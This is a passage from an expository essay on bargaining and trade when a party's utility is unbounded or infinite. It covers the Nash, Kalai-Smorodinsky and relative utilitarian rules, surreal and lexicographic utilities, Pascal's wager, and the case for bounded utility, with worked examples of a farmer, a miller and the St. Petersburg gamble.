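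The Nash product is M·q·(1 − q), which is largest at q = ½. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires q = 1 − q, so it also selects ½. Both rules give the parties utilities of M/2 and ½ for every M. If the parties instead maximize the sum of their utilities, qM + 1 − q, A gets her best outcome for certain whenever M is greater than 1. If they insist on equal gains, they need qM = 1 − q, so each gets M/(M + 1).

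| Cap M | Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky | Plain sum | Equal gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | (2, ½) | (4, 0) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| 1,024 | (512, ½) | (1,024, 0) | (0.999, 0.999) |
| 1,048,576 | (524,288, ½) | (1,048,576, 0) | (0.999999, 0.999999) |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions agree here because the best deals lie on a straight line. Dividing A's utilities by M turns every capped version into the same symmetric problem, so any rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, invariance and anonymity gives each party half. On other sets of deals, the two rules can choose different outcomes. If M is 1,024 and the parties lose every deal worth more than 512 to A, Nash's solution stays at (512, ½) because that deal is still available, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (341, ⅔) because A's best possible utility has halved.

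The plain sum and the equal-gains rule both depend on the units of A's utility. A high cap gives A everything under the plain sum, but under equal gains it leaves her only a tiny chance of her outcome, because that chance is enough to match B's gain. At the highest cap in the table, her chance is less than one in a million.

A ceiling on A's utility isn't enough if her utility has no floor. Suppose B can threaten to reduce A's utility by L if the talks fail, without losing anything himself, so that the disagreement point is (−L, 0). The Nash product is now (qM + L)·(1 − q), and maximizing it gives B a utility of ½ + L/(2M), up to a limit of 1. A threat of size M therefore gets him his favourite outcome for certain. Because A's utility has no floor, B can make a large enough threat whatever the cap. Treutlein discusses a 1953 version of Nash's theory in which the parties choose their threats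 before they bargain, and shows that its result can leave a party worse off than not cooperating.

### Why raising the cap doesn't solve the uncapped bargain

One possible answer is the limit of the capped bargain's solution as the cap M grows. Under Nash's rule, B's utility is ½ at every cap and A's grows without limit, so the answer would seem to be an even chance for each party.

The parties cannot sign that deal, because the other half of the lottery needs a particular outcome and the list has no last one. If they use outcome 20 for that half, their expected utilities are (524,288, ½). Both would do better with a quarter chance of outcome 22, which gives (1,048,576, ¾). The lottery that was best under the cap is therefore not even Pareto-optimal without it. Using a St. Petersburg gamble for that half would give A an infinite expected utility, but so would a smaller chance of the same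 gamble, and B would prefer the smaller chance.

As the cap on A's utility rises, the utilities under the equal-gains rule approach (1, 1). The chance of A's outcome falls towards zero, so the lotteries approach B's favourite outcome for certain. The parties can sign this limiting agreement, but it is the wrong one because it gives A 0 instead of 1.

The axioms rule out any other way of extending the two solutions to the uncapped bargain. Suppose a rule agrees with Nash's solution at every cap M and selects a deal with finite utilities when there is no cap. Those utilities are feasible once the cap is high enough, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule must select them at every higher cap too. But Nash's solution gives A a utility of M/2, which changes with the cap. The monotonicity axiom leads to a similar contradiction for a rule that agrees with Kalai and Smorodinsky's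 solution at every cap. Removing the cap raises A's best possible utility and leaves B's at 1, so A should get at least M/2 for every M, which is impossible if A's utility is finite.

Invariance creates a further difficulty, which doesn't depend on caps. Without a cap, the parties can reach every pair that gives A a finite amount of 0 or more and B at least 0 but less than 1, as well as the pair (0, 1). Doubling all of A's utilities leaves this set unchanged, so a rule that selects one pair must select the same pair as before. But invariance also requires A's utility in that pair to double. The only finite number equal to its own double is 0, so any single-valued rule that disregards the units of utility must give A nothing.

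### Adding the parties' utilities

The parties could instead adopt a shared utility function and choose whatever ranks highest on it. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that such a function has to take a particular form. Suppose the shared preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and suppose that whenever every party finds one prospect at least as good as another, the shared preferences do too. Then the shared utility function is, up to rescaling, a weighted sum of the parties' own:

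u = λ_A·u_A + λ_B·u_B

with neither weight negative. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired, and that the theorem doesn't identify the weights.

If the farmer and the miller maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, how they divide the gain depends on the weights. With equal weights, the best price between 25 and 50 sacks is 25, and the miller gets the whole gain. Multiplying the farmer's utilities by 1,000 leaves her preferences unchanged, but it moves the best price to 50 sacks and gives her the whole gain.

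Treutlein proves that parties who act separately need to use the same set of weights on their utilities. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total number of units spent on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, and each person who spends x units on it adds √(2x) to his utility. If each spends everything on their own goal, their utilities are 10 and 3.16. In Nash's solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal, for utilities of about 11.3 and 3.85. Both then act as if one unit of Bob's utility were worth about 1.9 units of Alice's. If they used different weights, both could gain if one spent more on Bob's goal and the other spent less.

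Nash's solution also maximizes a weighted sum, with each party's weight inversely proportional to their gain. In the capped example, A gains M/2 and B gains ½, so the ratio of A's weight to B's is 1/M, which approaches zero as the cap rises.

Without a cap, no weights for the sum are satisfactory. Suppose B's utility has a weight of 1 and A's has a weight of one billionth. Outcome 30 is worth 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, to A, so it adds about 1.07 to the sum and beats B's favourite outcome. Outcome 31 then beats outcome 30. With any positive weight on A, the sum has no maximum and B's wishes have no effect on the choice. If A's weight is zero, the sum has its maximum at B's favourite outcome.

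### Normalizing by range or by variance

One common proposal fixes the weights by rescaling each person's utility so that the worst alternative is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. Peitler and Schlag derive this rule by relaxing the axioms of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable demands. For bargaining, they recommend taking the best and worst from the options currently available, and for public policy, from everything that could possibly be available.

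If A's utility has no ceiling, her range is infinite and the rescaling has no meaning. Treating division by infinity as zero gives her no weight. Peitler and Schlag avoid the problem by applying their axioms only to cases in which each person has a best and a worst among all possible alternatives. This restriction is stronger than a single bargain needs. If unlimited amounts of grain count as possible, it excludes the farmer's case, even though every deal she and the miller could make has a finite value.

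Normalization by variance uses the spread of a person's utilities instead of their highest and lowest values. Treutlein reports an argument for it by William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord. If people vote by submitting utility functions, and little is known about what they will submit, equal variances give them equal chances of changing the result.

Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than no deal. In his example, two players each choose between two actions, and without a compromise both get 0. The possible results are:

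| Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Utility of player 1 | Utility of player 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | Default | 0 | 0 |
| Default | Other | −3 | −1 |
| Other | Default | −1 | 3 |
| Other | Other | −4 | 2 |

If the four results are equally likely, both players' utilities have the same variance, so normalization doesn't change their relative weights. The sum is largest in the third row, where player 1 loses 1 and player 2 gains 3, so player 1 has no reason to take part.

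The example is a slightly unfair test of the method because player 1 can't gain from any of the four results, so the players have no trade to make. But adding a possible trade doesn't fix the problem. If the players could also reach a fifth result worth ½ to each, and all five were equally likely, the normalized sum would still favour the third row.

Variance has a second problem when utility is unbounded, because it depends on the probabilities that someone assigns to the outcomes. If outcome n in the earlier example has a probability proportional to 3⁻ⁿ, A's variance is infinite and her weight is zero. If the probabilities are proportional to 5⁻ⁿ, her variance is finite, so her weight is positive and her largest outcomes dominate the sum.

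### Armstrong's proposal

In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong (2013) wanted a normalization that reflects the parties' power. Each party's utility is 0 at the default, where they don't trade, and 1 at the outcome they would get if they also controlled the other party's decisions. Both parties then maximize the sum of their normalized utilities.

Armstrong's example is a trade between a galactic republic and a slug that may own one leaf. The republic can gain at most a leaf, while the slug could gain a galaxy's resources, so the normalization scales the republic's utility up enormously and the slug's down enormously. The republic's preferences therefore almost entirely determine which outcome maximizes the sum. Armstrong considers this an advantage of the proposal, since a powerful party would never accept an equal weighting with a slug.

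The proposal assumes that each party's best outcome exists and has a finite value. If A's utility is unbounded and B can offer her outcomes of unlimited value, the difference between her default and her best outcome is infinite, so her weight is zero. This holds even if she controls nearly everything.

Armstrong accepts that a party can lose from a deal under this rule. If the normalized results on offer are no deal and (½, −¼), the rule selects the second. Because the two normalized results can't sum to less than 0 and neither party can gain more than 1, a party never loses more than the most it could have won. For the republic that is one leaf, but for a party with an unbounded utility function it sets no limit on the loss.

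He defends the risk of losing by supposing that the parties know nothing about whom they will meet. Each party is then equally likely to be on either side of a lopsided deal, and the average of the two sides is at least what the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give. A commenter suspected that this argument repeats the mistake in the two-envelope paradox by treating a partner with twice one's own power as exactly as likely as a partner with half. Another problem is that the normalized value of 1 stands for a different amount of real utility with each partner, so a high average in normalized units may be a poor average by the party's own standards.

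Another commenter showed how strongly the rule favours people who are easily satisfied. Two people own one unit of a resource each. The first values every unit equally. The second values any further resource only a ninth as much, and values nothing beyond 1.9 units. He could gain at most 0.1 units of utility, so the normalization multiplies his utility by ten. The rule then gives him 1.9 units of the resource and leaves the first person with 0.1. A further commenter pointed out that people could profit under such a system by changing their own utility functions. Someone with unbounded utility would benefit from acquiring a low ceiling, or at least from pretending to have one.

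Armstrong mentions a variant that allows only deals from which nobody loses, though he expects parties to do worse under it on average. Treutlein thinks a compromise has to leave everyone better off, so he rejects the original proposal. He also sees little merit in that proposal maximizing a sum, since the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions each maximize some weighted sum as well.

### Relative utilitarian bargaining

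Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends a rule close to Armstrong's variant. It considers only deals that leave nobody worse off than no deal, and from these it selects the ones that maximize

(x_A − d_A) / (m_A − d_A) + (x_B − d_B) / (m_B − d_B)

This rule adds the two fractions that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule makes equal. For the farmer's harvest, it gives a price of 36.4 sacks, about half a sack lower than the other two rules give.

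Peitler argues that those rules are irrational as group decisions. Suppose an arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two people. Under Nash's solution, she should toss a coin, which ranks above giving the item to either person directly. But nobody who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can strictly prefer a lottery to each of its possible results. Peitler therefore adopts the axiom that a deal that is optimal when the parties can't use lotteries must remain among the optimal deals when they can. A second axiom requires that any mixture of two optimal deals is also optimal when the reachable set is convex. Only the relative utilitarian rule satisfies these two axioms together with Pareto optimality, invariance, a weak form of symmetry and a weak form of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

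The obvious objection is that tossing the coin is fair. Peitler answers that people may value a public toss as a procedure, which would make it a different outcome from a direct gift, so the arbitrator could prefer it. To test the principle itself, one should imagine a secret toss. It is less clear why a secret toss should have no value to someone who cares about equal chances.

In the capped example, this disagreement affects the whole result. A lottery with chance q of A's best outcome, and B's best outcome otherwise, gives A the fraction q of her largest gain and B the fraction 1 − q of his, so the sum is 1 whatever q is. The relative utilitarian rule therefore ranks A's best outcome, B's best outcome, and every lottery between them equally, and the parties would need some other principle to choose. If they could also reach an outcome that gives each of them 60% of their largest gain,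 the sum would be 1.2 and the rule would select it.

Peitler assumes that the reachable set is compact, so the theorem doesn't cover the uncapped bargain. The weak form of independence avoids the earlier contradiction, because it applies only when each party's best possible utility stays the same, and raising the cap changes A's. But Pareto optimality alone still rules out every outcome except B's favourite. The formula also points to that outcome if any finite gain counts as a zero fraction of an infinite one.

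Peitler also designs a game through which the parties could reach a relative utilitarian deal without an arbitrator who knows their utilities. Each party proposes an outcome and assigns each person a positive probability, which represents how good the outcome is for that person compared with their best outcome. If the proposals are identical, the outcome takes effect. If they differ, the proposal whose probabilities have the higher total usually goes to a vote. Anyone who thinks the proposal overstates its value to them can reject it. They then have the probability it assigned them of choosing any outcome they like, and otherwise there is no deal.

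This keeps the claims honest when every party has a best outcome. If A has none, she can reject any proposal worth a finite amount to her, because even a one-in-a-million chance to name an outcome is worth more to her if she names one she values highly enough. When she gets to name the outcome, she has no best choice, so the game has no equilibrium.

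## Outcomes worth infinitely more than others

A party whose utility has no ceiling can always ask for something better, which is why the uncapped bargain had no solution. The farmer who puts her daughter's life above any quantity of grain would, if her daughter were ill, prefer any rise in the chance of recovery to any number of sacks. Her preferences violate continuity, but no outcome is infinitely better for her than a certain recovery. Her stake in the recovery is therefore infinite but not unbounded, a distinction Lehmann drew in discussing Aumann's argument. It matters a great deal in bargaining, because a bargain with infinite stakes can still have a solution if the stakes are not unbounded.

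### Why the symbol ∞ is not enough

The obvious way to model the farmer's preferences is to give her daughter's recovery a utility of ∞. Any positive probability p of recovery then has an expected utility of p·∞ = ∞.

Pascal's wager has the same defect. Pascal argued that wagering for God has infinite expected utility as long as God's existence has some positive probability, while wagering against has only finite expected utility. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) develops an objection from Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff that, if Pascal's premises are true, every action is as good as every other. Someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads also has an infinite expectation. So does someone who wagers only if a die lands on six, and even someone who goes for a beer instead, since there is some chance that he will end up wagering for God anyway.

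The farmer would be indifferent between a 90% chance of recovery and a 1% chance, so she would trade the first for the second without compensation. Smaller prizes would also make no difference to her choices. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) describes three coin tosses that each pay ∞ on heads. On tails, the first pays nothing, the second pays 10,000 and the third loses 10,000, yet all three have the same expected utility. If tails brings an infinite loss instead, the expected utility is undefined, even when heads is nine times as likely as tails.

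*Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) identifies continuity as an axiom that anyone with the farmer's preferences must violate. The farmer still accepts that a gamble gets better when one of its prizes improves and when the better prize becomes more likely, but an agent who uses ∞ as a utility violates both principles. George Schlesinger proposed adding a rule to Pascal's wager that breaks ties in favor of the higher chance of the infinite prize. Hájek finds the rule plausible but notes that Pascal never stated it.

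### Rankings that keep the chances apart

A pair of numbers, like the one used for Maggie's ranking of the aquarium and the park, describes the farmer's preferences better. The pair is (p, m), where p is the chance of recovery and m is her grain in sacks. She prefers the option with the higher p and compares m only when p is equal. Such a ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that lists of this kind, if long enough, can represent the preferences of agents who violate continuity but satisfy the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

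The same ranking can be written as a single utility,

u = ωp + m

where ω is an infinite number. A deal that raises p by x and costs c sacks changes her utility by ωx − c. This is positive for every ordinary positive number x, however small, and every finite c.

The formula requires a number system in which ω/2 is less than ω and ω is less than ω + 1. Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers, which John Conway introduced in the 1970s. Each surreal number is defined by two sets of earlier numbers, a lower set and an upper set. Both sets are empty for 0. The lower set contains only 0 for the number 1, and 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on for ω, and the upper set is empty for both. Infinite surreal numbers can be added, multiplied and divided like finite ones, and ω − ω is 0. Chen and Rubio prove a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for surreal utilities. Their version includes a form of continuity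 because it also allows infinitesimal probabilities, greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. By the formula, the farmer values one sack exactly as much as a 1/ω chance of her daughter's recovery.

The formula and the pairs therefore give different results for infinitesimal chances. A farmer who compares pairs would give all her grain to raise the chance by 1/ω, while one who uses the formula would give at most one sack.

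Lehmann also gives some outcomes infinite utilities but compares them more coarsely. One positive number x counts as larger than another, y, only if (x − y)/x is at least some ordinary positive number, so the comparison ignores differences that are infinitely small in proportion to x. Lehmann's *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* motivates this with two lotteries. One offers a holiday in Hawaii with probability p and otherwise nothing, and the other offers the same chance of the holiday and otherwise a magazine. If the holiday is worth 1 and the magazine an infinitesimal ε, the lotteries are worth p and p + (1 − p)ε. Lehmann thinks a reasonable person could be indifferent between them, even if she would be pleased to get the magazine on its own. Independence then fails as well as continuity. Some people may think about lottery tickets this way, but the rule would be disastrous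 for a trader. The farmer would be indifferent to giving away all her grain for nothing, as long as her daughter had some chance of recovery.

Bartha compares utilities using ratios, without new kinds of number. If A is worse than B, the utility of A relative to B is the probability p for which A is about as good as a gamble with probability p of B and a fixed bad outcome Z otherwise. Let B be certain recovery and Z be neither recovery nor grain. A half chance of recovery then has a relative utility of ½, and 100 sacks have a relative utility of 0, because any positive chance of recovery is better than the sacks. For someone who gives God's existence a probability of q, Pascal's wager has a relative utility of q and the coin toss has a relative utility of q/2, which answers the mixed-strategy objection. However, adding 100 sacks to a half chance of recovery leaves its relative utility at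 ½, so Bartha needs a further test to break such ties. Oppy, in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, objects that the method assumes there are no infinitesimal probabilities, even though these may be no more suspect than infinite utilities.

Suppose the farmer's daughter has a half chance of recovery and the farmer has 100 sacks. The methods give these answers:

| Offer | Plain ∞ | Pairs | Surreal formula | Lehmann | Relative utility |
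| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance rises by 10⁻⁹, for 100 sacks | Indifferent | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Nothing, for 100 sacks | Indifferent | Refuse | Refuse | Indifferent | Tied without a further test |
| Chance rises by 1/ω, for 2 sacks | Not covered | Accept | Refuse | Not covered | Not covered |

Hájek also objects that the surreal and lexicographic repairs allow outcomes better than salvation, which Pascal thought impossible. In the surreal version, for example, ω + 1 is greater than ω. This makes the repairs less faithful to Pascal but more useful for describing trade, because the farmer would still like some grain after her daughter recovers.

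None of these methods gives anyone a reason to adopt such preferences. Bartha points out that calling salvation infinitely valuable presupposes that one would give up any worldly prize for a chance of it.

### What an ordinary seller can charge

The examples in the rest of this section apply these definitions to trade and, except where a source is named, are not published results.

Suppose a physician who cares only about grain offers a treatment that raises the daughter's chance of recovery by one in a billion. The farmer would gain 10⁻⁹·ω and lose at most 100 sacks, so she would pay all 100. If the physician knows this and has no competitors, he can charge her everything she owns.

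He also has little reason to offer her a better treatment. Say that raising the chance by x costs him 200x sacks, so a rise of 25 percentage points costs 50. If he can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, his most profitable one is the smallest dose he can sell, for 100 sacks. If they instead follow Nash's rule, they choose a price t and a rise x to maximize

(ωx − t)·(t − 200x)

The infinite part of this product is ω·x·(t − 200x), which increases with t, so the farmer still pays all 100 sacks. With t = 100, it is largest at x = ¼. Half of her grain now pays for treatment, and the physician keeps the other 50 sacks. A stronger bargaining position gets her more treatment but leaves her with no more grain.

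She may have a good reason to refuse the first offer, though. Another physician might offer tomorrow to raise her daughter's chance of survival by one in a thousand for 100 sacks. She should keep her grain if the probability of that offer is greater than one in a million. Grain is worth almost nothing to her compared with her daughter's life, but she may be able to trade it for a better chance of saving her daughter.

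A very large finite value could explain the same behaviour. If the farmer has 100 sacks and every treatment raises the chance of recovery by at least one in a billion, she makes the same purchases whether she values recovery infinitely or at a trillion sacks. Hájek similarly notes that Pascal's argument would work with a finite reward large enough to persuade the most sceptical person who gives God's existence a positive, non-infinitesimal probability.

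Chen and Rubio reply with the case of Theresa, who must choose between two gods that each offer an afterlife worth ω. She gives Odin a probability of 0.6 and Ra 0.4, and her utility is linear in money. The cult of Ra can't pay her to switch, because 0.2ω is greater than any sum of money. If salvation had a finite value n, a payment of more than 0.2n would persuade her. This distinguishes the two kinds of preference, but only if there is no limit to what the cult could pay. If everyone knows that the cult has a million dollars, it also can't pay her to switch when n is finite but large enough.

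Chen and Rubio concede that a bribe could work on Theresa too, if her probabilities for the two gods differed by a small enough infinitesimal. They also describe Blaise, who won't sell his ticket to salvation at any price until he sees so much evidence against it that his confidence in it becomes infinitesimal, after which he would sell for a finite price. Ordinary evidence couldn't make his confidence infinitesimal if he updates by Bayes' rule. A piece of evidence that is a million times more likely if the ticket is fake divides his odds that it's real by a million, and any finite number of such pieces still leaves those odds above every infinitesimal.

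### A dispute with someone whose stakes are finite

Suppose A and B have to choose between two outcomes. The first is worth ω to A and nothing to B, and the second is worth 1 to B and nothing to A. If they fail to agree, both get 0. They can also agree on a lottery that gives A her outcome with probability p. The Nash product is

ωp·(1 − p)

which is largest at p = ½. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule sets p equal to 1 − p and gives the same answer. A's infinite stake wins her no larger share than B's, just as raising the cap on her utility won her nothing earlier.

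Lehmann's distinction matters here. Unlike in the uncapped bargain, A has a best outcome, and every lottery between the two outcomes is Pareto-optimal.

The result changes if A can also pay B. Measure money in sacks, let B's outcome be worth one sack to him, and suppose A has W sacks and pays t of them. The Nash product is now

(ωp − t)·(1 − p + t)

Its infinite part is ω·p·(1 − p + t), which increases with t, so A pays everything she has. With t = W, the factor multiplying ω is p·(1 + W − p), which is largest at p = (1 + W)/2, or at p = 1 if she has at least one sack.

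The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives A and B equal fractions of their largest possible gains. A's largest possible gain is ω. B's is within an infinitesimal of 1 + W, because A would give all her money for the slightest chance of her outcome. The fractions are equal when p = (1 + W)/(2 + W).

| A's money (sacks) | A pays | A's chance under Nash | A's chance under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
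| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ½ | ½ | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 101/102 |

In the last row, A gives up 100 sacks to overcome an objection that is worth one sack to B. If her outcome were worth only 60 sacks to her, Nash's solution would give it to her for 30, and she would keep the other 70. She gives up all 100 once it is worth 200 or more, so raising the value to infinity changes nothing further. A's infinite stake therefore doesn't entitle her to a larger share, but it makes her willing to give up all her sacks for one.

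### When both parties have a supreme good

Suppose the miller is the sick girl's uncle and also puts her recovery above any amount of grain. He and the farmer then have the same supreme good. Unless one of them can raise the girl's chance of recovery with less grain, they can't trade, because moving grain between them helps one and harms the other. Suppose a sack raises her chance by 0.1 percentage points if spent on the village physician and by 0.2 if spent on one in the city, and only the miller can travel. The farmer should then give him her 100 sacks, which raises the girl's chance by 20 points instead of 10. The farmer doesn't need a contract, because the miller also wants to spend the grain on treatment.

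If each family values its own child's recovery infinitely more than other goods, a market can have no price at which supply equals demand. Suppose several families own some grain and some doses of a scarce medicine, and each dose raises the chance that one child recovers. At any positive price for grain, every family wants to exchange all its grain for medicine, and nobody wants to buy the grain. If grain is free, every family wants unlimited amounts of it. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's 1954 proof that market-clearing prices exist does not apply here, because it assumes continuous preferences. Adding a merchant who has ten doses and wants only grain can make such a price possible. If the families have 1,000 sacks between them and keep their own medicine, they buy his doses at 100 sacks per dose and are left with no grain.

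Two parties may also have opposed supreme goods. Suppose A and B each value a different outcome at ω, only one of the outcomes can happen, and A could pay B t sacks. The Nash product is

(ωp − t)·(ω(1 − p) + t)

The two factors always add up to ω, so their product is largest when they are equal. With ordinary probabilities, this requires p = ½ and t = 0. Neither party would sell even a billionth of their chance for the other's whole fortune, so they can bargain only over the probability.

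A and B can still gain by agreeing not to waste grain. Suppose each has 100 sacks and could use them to raise the chance of their own outcome by ten percentage points. If both do so, the chance of each outcome stays at ½ and the grain is gone.

| | B saves | B spends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A saves | Each gets 0.5ω + 100 | A gets 0.4ω + 100, B gets 0.6ω |
| A spends | A gets 0.6ω, B gets 0.4ω + 100 | Each gets 0.5ω |

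This is a Prisoner's Dilemma: each party does better by spending, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither spent. With a binding agreement, each keeps 100 sacks. Without one, the prospect of future dealings can't keep them honest, although it often does in ordinary dilemmas. If they face a new dispute like this every year, a party who breaks the agreement once gains about 0.1ω. The other can retaliate by spending every year afterwards, but the first party then loses only 100 sacks a year. At any fixed positive discount rate, those losses add up to a finite total, which is too small to deter the breach.

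In *Non-Archimedean Game Theory*, Fiaschi and Cococcioni (2020) extend Prisoner's Dilemmas to infinite and infinitesimal payoffs and simulate them numerically. They suggest energy markets and international trade as possible applications.

Cococcioni, Fiaschi and Lambertini (2021), in *Non-Archimedean Zero-Sum Games*, compute equilibria for games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. A payoff there can combine several goods, each infinitely more important than the next. In one example, a player of rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move. When only the main payoffs count, the game has infinitely many equilibria, including one in which this player uses the three usual moves equally often and never the fourth. With a second set of payoffs that matter infinitely less, the player chooses rock about two-fifths of the time, paper one-fifth, the fourth move two-fifths, and scissors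 never. The lesser payoffs have such a large effect because the main ones leave the player with many equally good strategies. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which has a single equilibrium, adding an infinitesimal payoff changes the probabilities only by infinitesimal amounts.

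## Limits on utilities and probabilities that make trade possible again

A St. Petersburg gamble has no finite price because each successive prize is twice as valuable and half as likely. A trader can give it a finite price if she caps the value she places on any prize, doubts the promises of larger prizes strongly enough, or ignores outcomes that are too unlikely. But each of these repairs also has to work for swaps, sequences of offers and bargains. Calculations below without a cited source apply published definitions to the earlier examples and are not published results.

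### A ceiling on utility

If utilities have a ceiling and a floor, every prospect has a finite expected utility. Gabriel Cramér suggested a ceiling in the same 1728 letter in which he proposed the square root. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that twenty million coins were worth no more than ten million, because ten million already satisfy every reasonable desire. If coins beyond ten million are worth nothing, the St. Petersburg gamble is worth about 24 coins. The exact ceiling hardly matters, because doubling it adds only about one coin to the gamble's value. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can enjoy at most 32 tablespoons of ice cream. For this person, a St. Petersburg gamble with prizes in tablespoons of ice cream is worth 6 tablespoons.

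Kenneth Arrow recommended bounded utility in 1970 because it avoids the paradox. That is a weak reason on its own, since a preference isn't wrong just because it makes decisions difficult. The axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954 provide a stronger one. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. In his system, a prospect is any assignment of outcomes to the possible states of the world, so the agent has to rank every contract that someone could describe. His last axiom, P7, matters for contracts with infinitely many outcomes:

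- If A is at least as good as every outcome that B could produce, then A is at least as good as B.
- If every outcome that B could produce is at least as good as A, then B is at least as good as A.

Both parts also apply when the agent considers only the states in which some event occurs. Peter Fishburn later proved that Savage's axioms imply bounded utility. To see where the axioms conflict with unbounded utility, suppose utility has no upper bound, let G be the St. Petersburg gamble, and let G⁺ be the same gamble with a first prize of 4 instead of 2.

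1. Replace every prize after toss N with a fixed prize worth 2ᴺ⁺¹. None of the original prizes after toss N is worth less than that, so by P7 the agent finds G at least as good as the altered gamble. The altered gamble has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of N + 2. Since N can be any number, G is better than every single outcome, and so is G⁺.
2. G is therefore at least as good as every outcome of G⁺, so by P7 it is at least as good as G⁺. The same reasoning makes G⁺ at least as good as G, so the agent is indifferent between them.
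3. But G⁺ pays more if the first toss is heads and the same otherwise, so Savage's other axioms require her to prefer it.

Without Savage's axiom P7, an agent can have an unbounded utility function, but that function may not rank contracts with infinitely many outcomes the way the agent does. The paper *utility need not be bounded* attributes the conflict between unbounded utility and axiom systems like Savage's to how those systems handle infinite games, and it proposes modified axioms. All preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms also satisfy the modified ones, which allow some preferences with unbounded utility as well.

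Robert Aumann objected that an agent without a ceiling on utility would stake a long and happy life on a tiny chance of some prize, and this objection doesn't depend on P7. If death has a utility of 0 and the long life a utility of 1, an agent with a ceiling of M never stakes that life on a chance smaller than 1/M. She can therefore estimate M by asking herself at what odds she would refuse even the best prize imaginable. The encyclopedia quotes Aumann's suggestion that the prize might be something other than money, such as entering a monastery, climbing a mountain, or doing research with spectacular results.

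His argument is less persuasive when other people's lives are at stake. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, note that on the most natural reading of utilitarianism, improving n lives by a given amount is n times as good as improving one. They find a lower limit on utility especially hard to believe, because extra years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

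### What an agent refuses near her ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

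If utility has a ceiling, this series of exchanges stops early. Suppose the person's utility for x years is x/(x + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. After five exchanges, she has a 0.99501 probability of living 100,000 years, and her expected utility is 0.9940160. The sixth exchange would reduce her probability by 0.1%, to 0.9940150. Its expected utility is below that number however many years it offers, so she refuses it.

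One could reply that she already has an enormous amount to lose. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a mechanism saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.1. A modified version saves 10,000, but one time in a hundred it partly fails and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it partly fails. Each change multiplies the number of lives by ten and puts only one life at risk. After a thousand changes, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise nobody. If saving 1,000 lives is within 1% of the ceiling on an agent's utility, she prefers the original, so she has to reject at least one of the changes.

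How close an agent is to her ceiling may also depend on events that she can't influence. If very many good lives exist in distant galaxies, she may care very little about a deal that improves lives nearby. This problem is less severe for some bounded functions. With a utility of 1 − 2⁻ˣ, adding a fixed amount to every outcome shrinks all differences in utility by the same factor, so her choices stay the same. But this function has no floor, and Beckstead and Thomas have an example that affects it too. Suppose n distant lives exist with some probability, and a local project would create a trillion times n lives if and only if those distant lives exist. An agent near her ceiling may prefer a second project that creates only n lives with less than a trillionth of that probability, because the second project succeeds when the distant lives don't exist. Two traders with the same values could therefore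 disagree about a local price because they have different beliefs about a distant galaxy.

Despite these costs, a ceiling on utility helps with several of the problems in trade. Before Anne and Ben open their envelopes, each envelope has the same finite expected utility for Anne, so she can't expect to gain from swapping at every amount she might find. If dollars above 1,024 are worth nothing to either of them, whoever finds 1,024 refuses to swap, and the refusals spread to smaller amounts, as they did when there was a largest amount. A ceiling also rules out McGee's bets, whose prizes have to keep doubling, and limits what a Pascal's mugger can promise.

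A bargain may still have no solution when A's utility is capped, if no outcome reaches the cap. In the earlier case, where A had an endless list of better outcomes, capping her utility gave a solution because one outcome reached the cap. If outcome n is instead worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ to her, none does, and outcome n + 1 is always slightly better than outcome n. But A and B lose almost nothing by settling for an outcome far down the list. A lottery with equal chances of outcome 40 and B's favourite leaves A less than one trillionth below ½, which she could approach but never reach.

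### Doubting the largest promises

The second repair is the one that a commenter proposed in reply to Christiano: the agent keeps an unbounded utility function but considers only prospects whose expected absolute utility is finite. This allows some infinite mixtures of such prospects as well as all finite ones. If the components have expected absolute utilities e₁, e₂, … and probabilities w₁, w₂, …, the mixture qualifies exactly when

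w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

is finite. With probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, components worth 1, 2, 3, … add up to 2. Components worth 2, 4, 8, … are the St. Petersburg gamble again.

The same condition determines whether Anne and Ben both want to swap. In Broome's version, each pair of amounts is two-thirds as likely as the one before. Call this ratio r. If Anne finds x dollars, and x is greater than 1, the other envelope contains on average

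x · (½ + 2r)/(1 + r)

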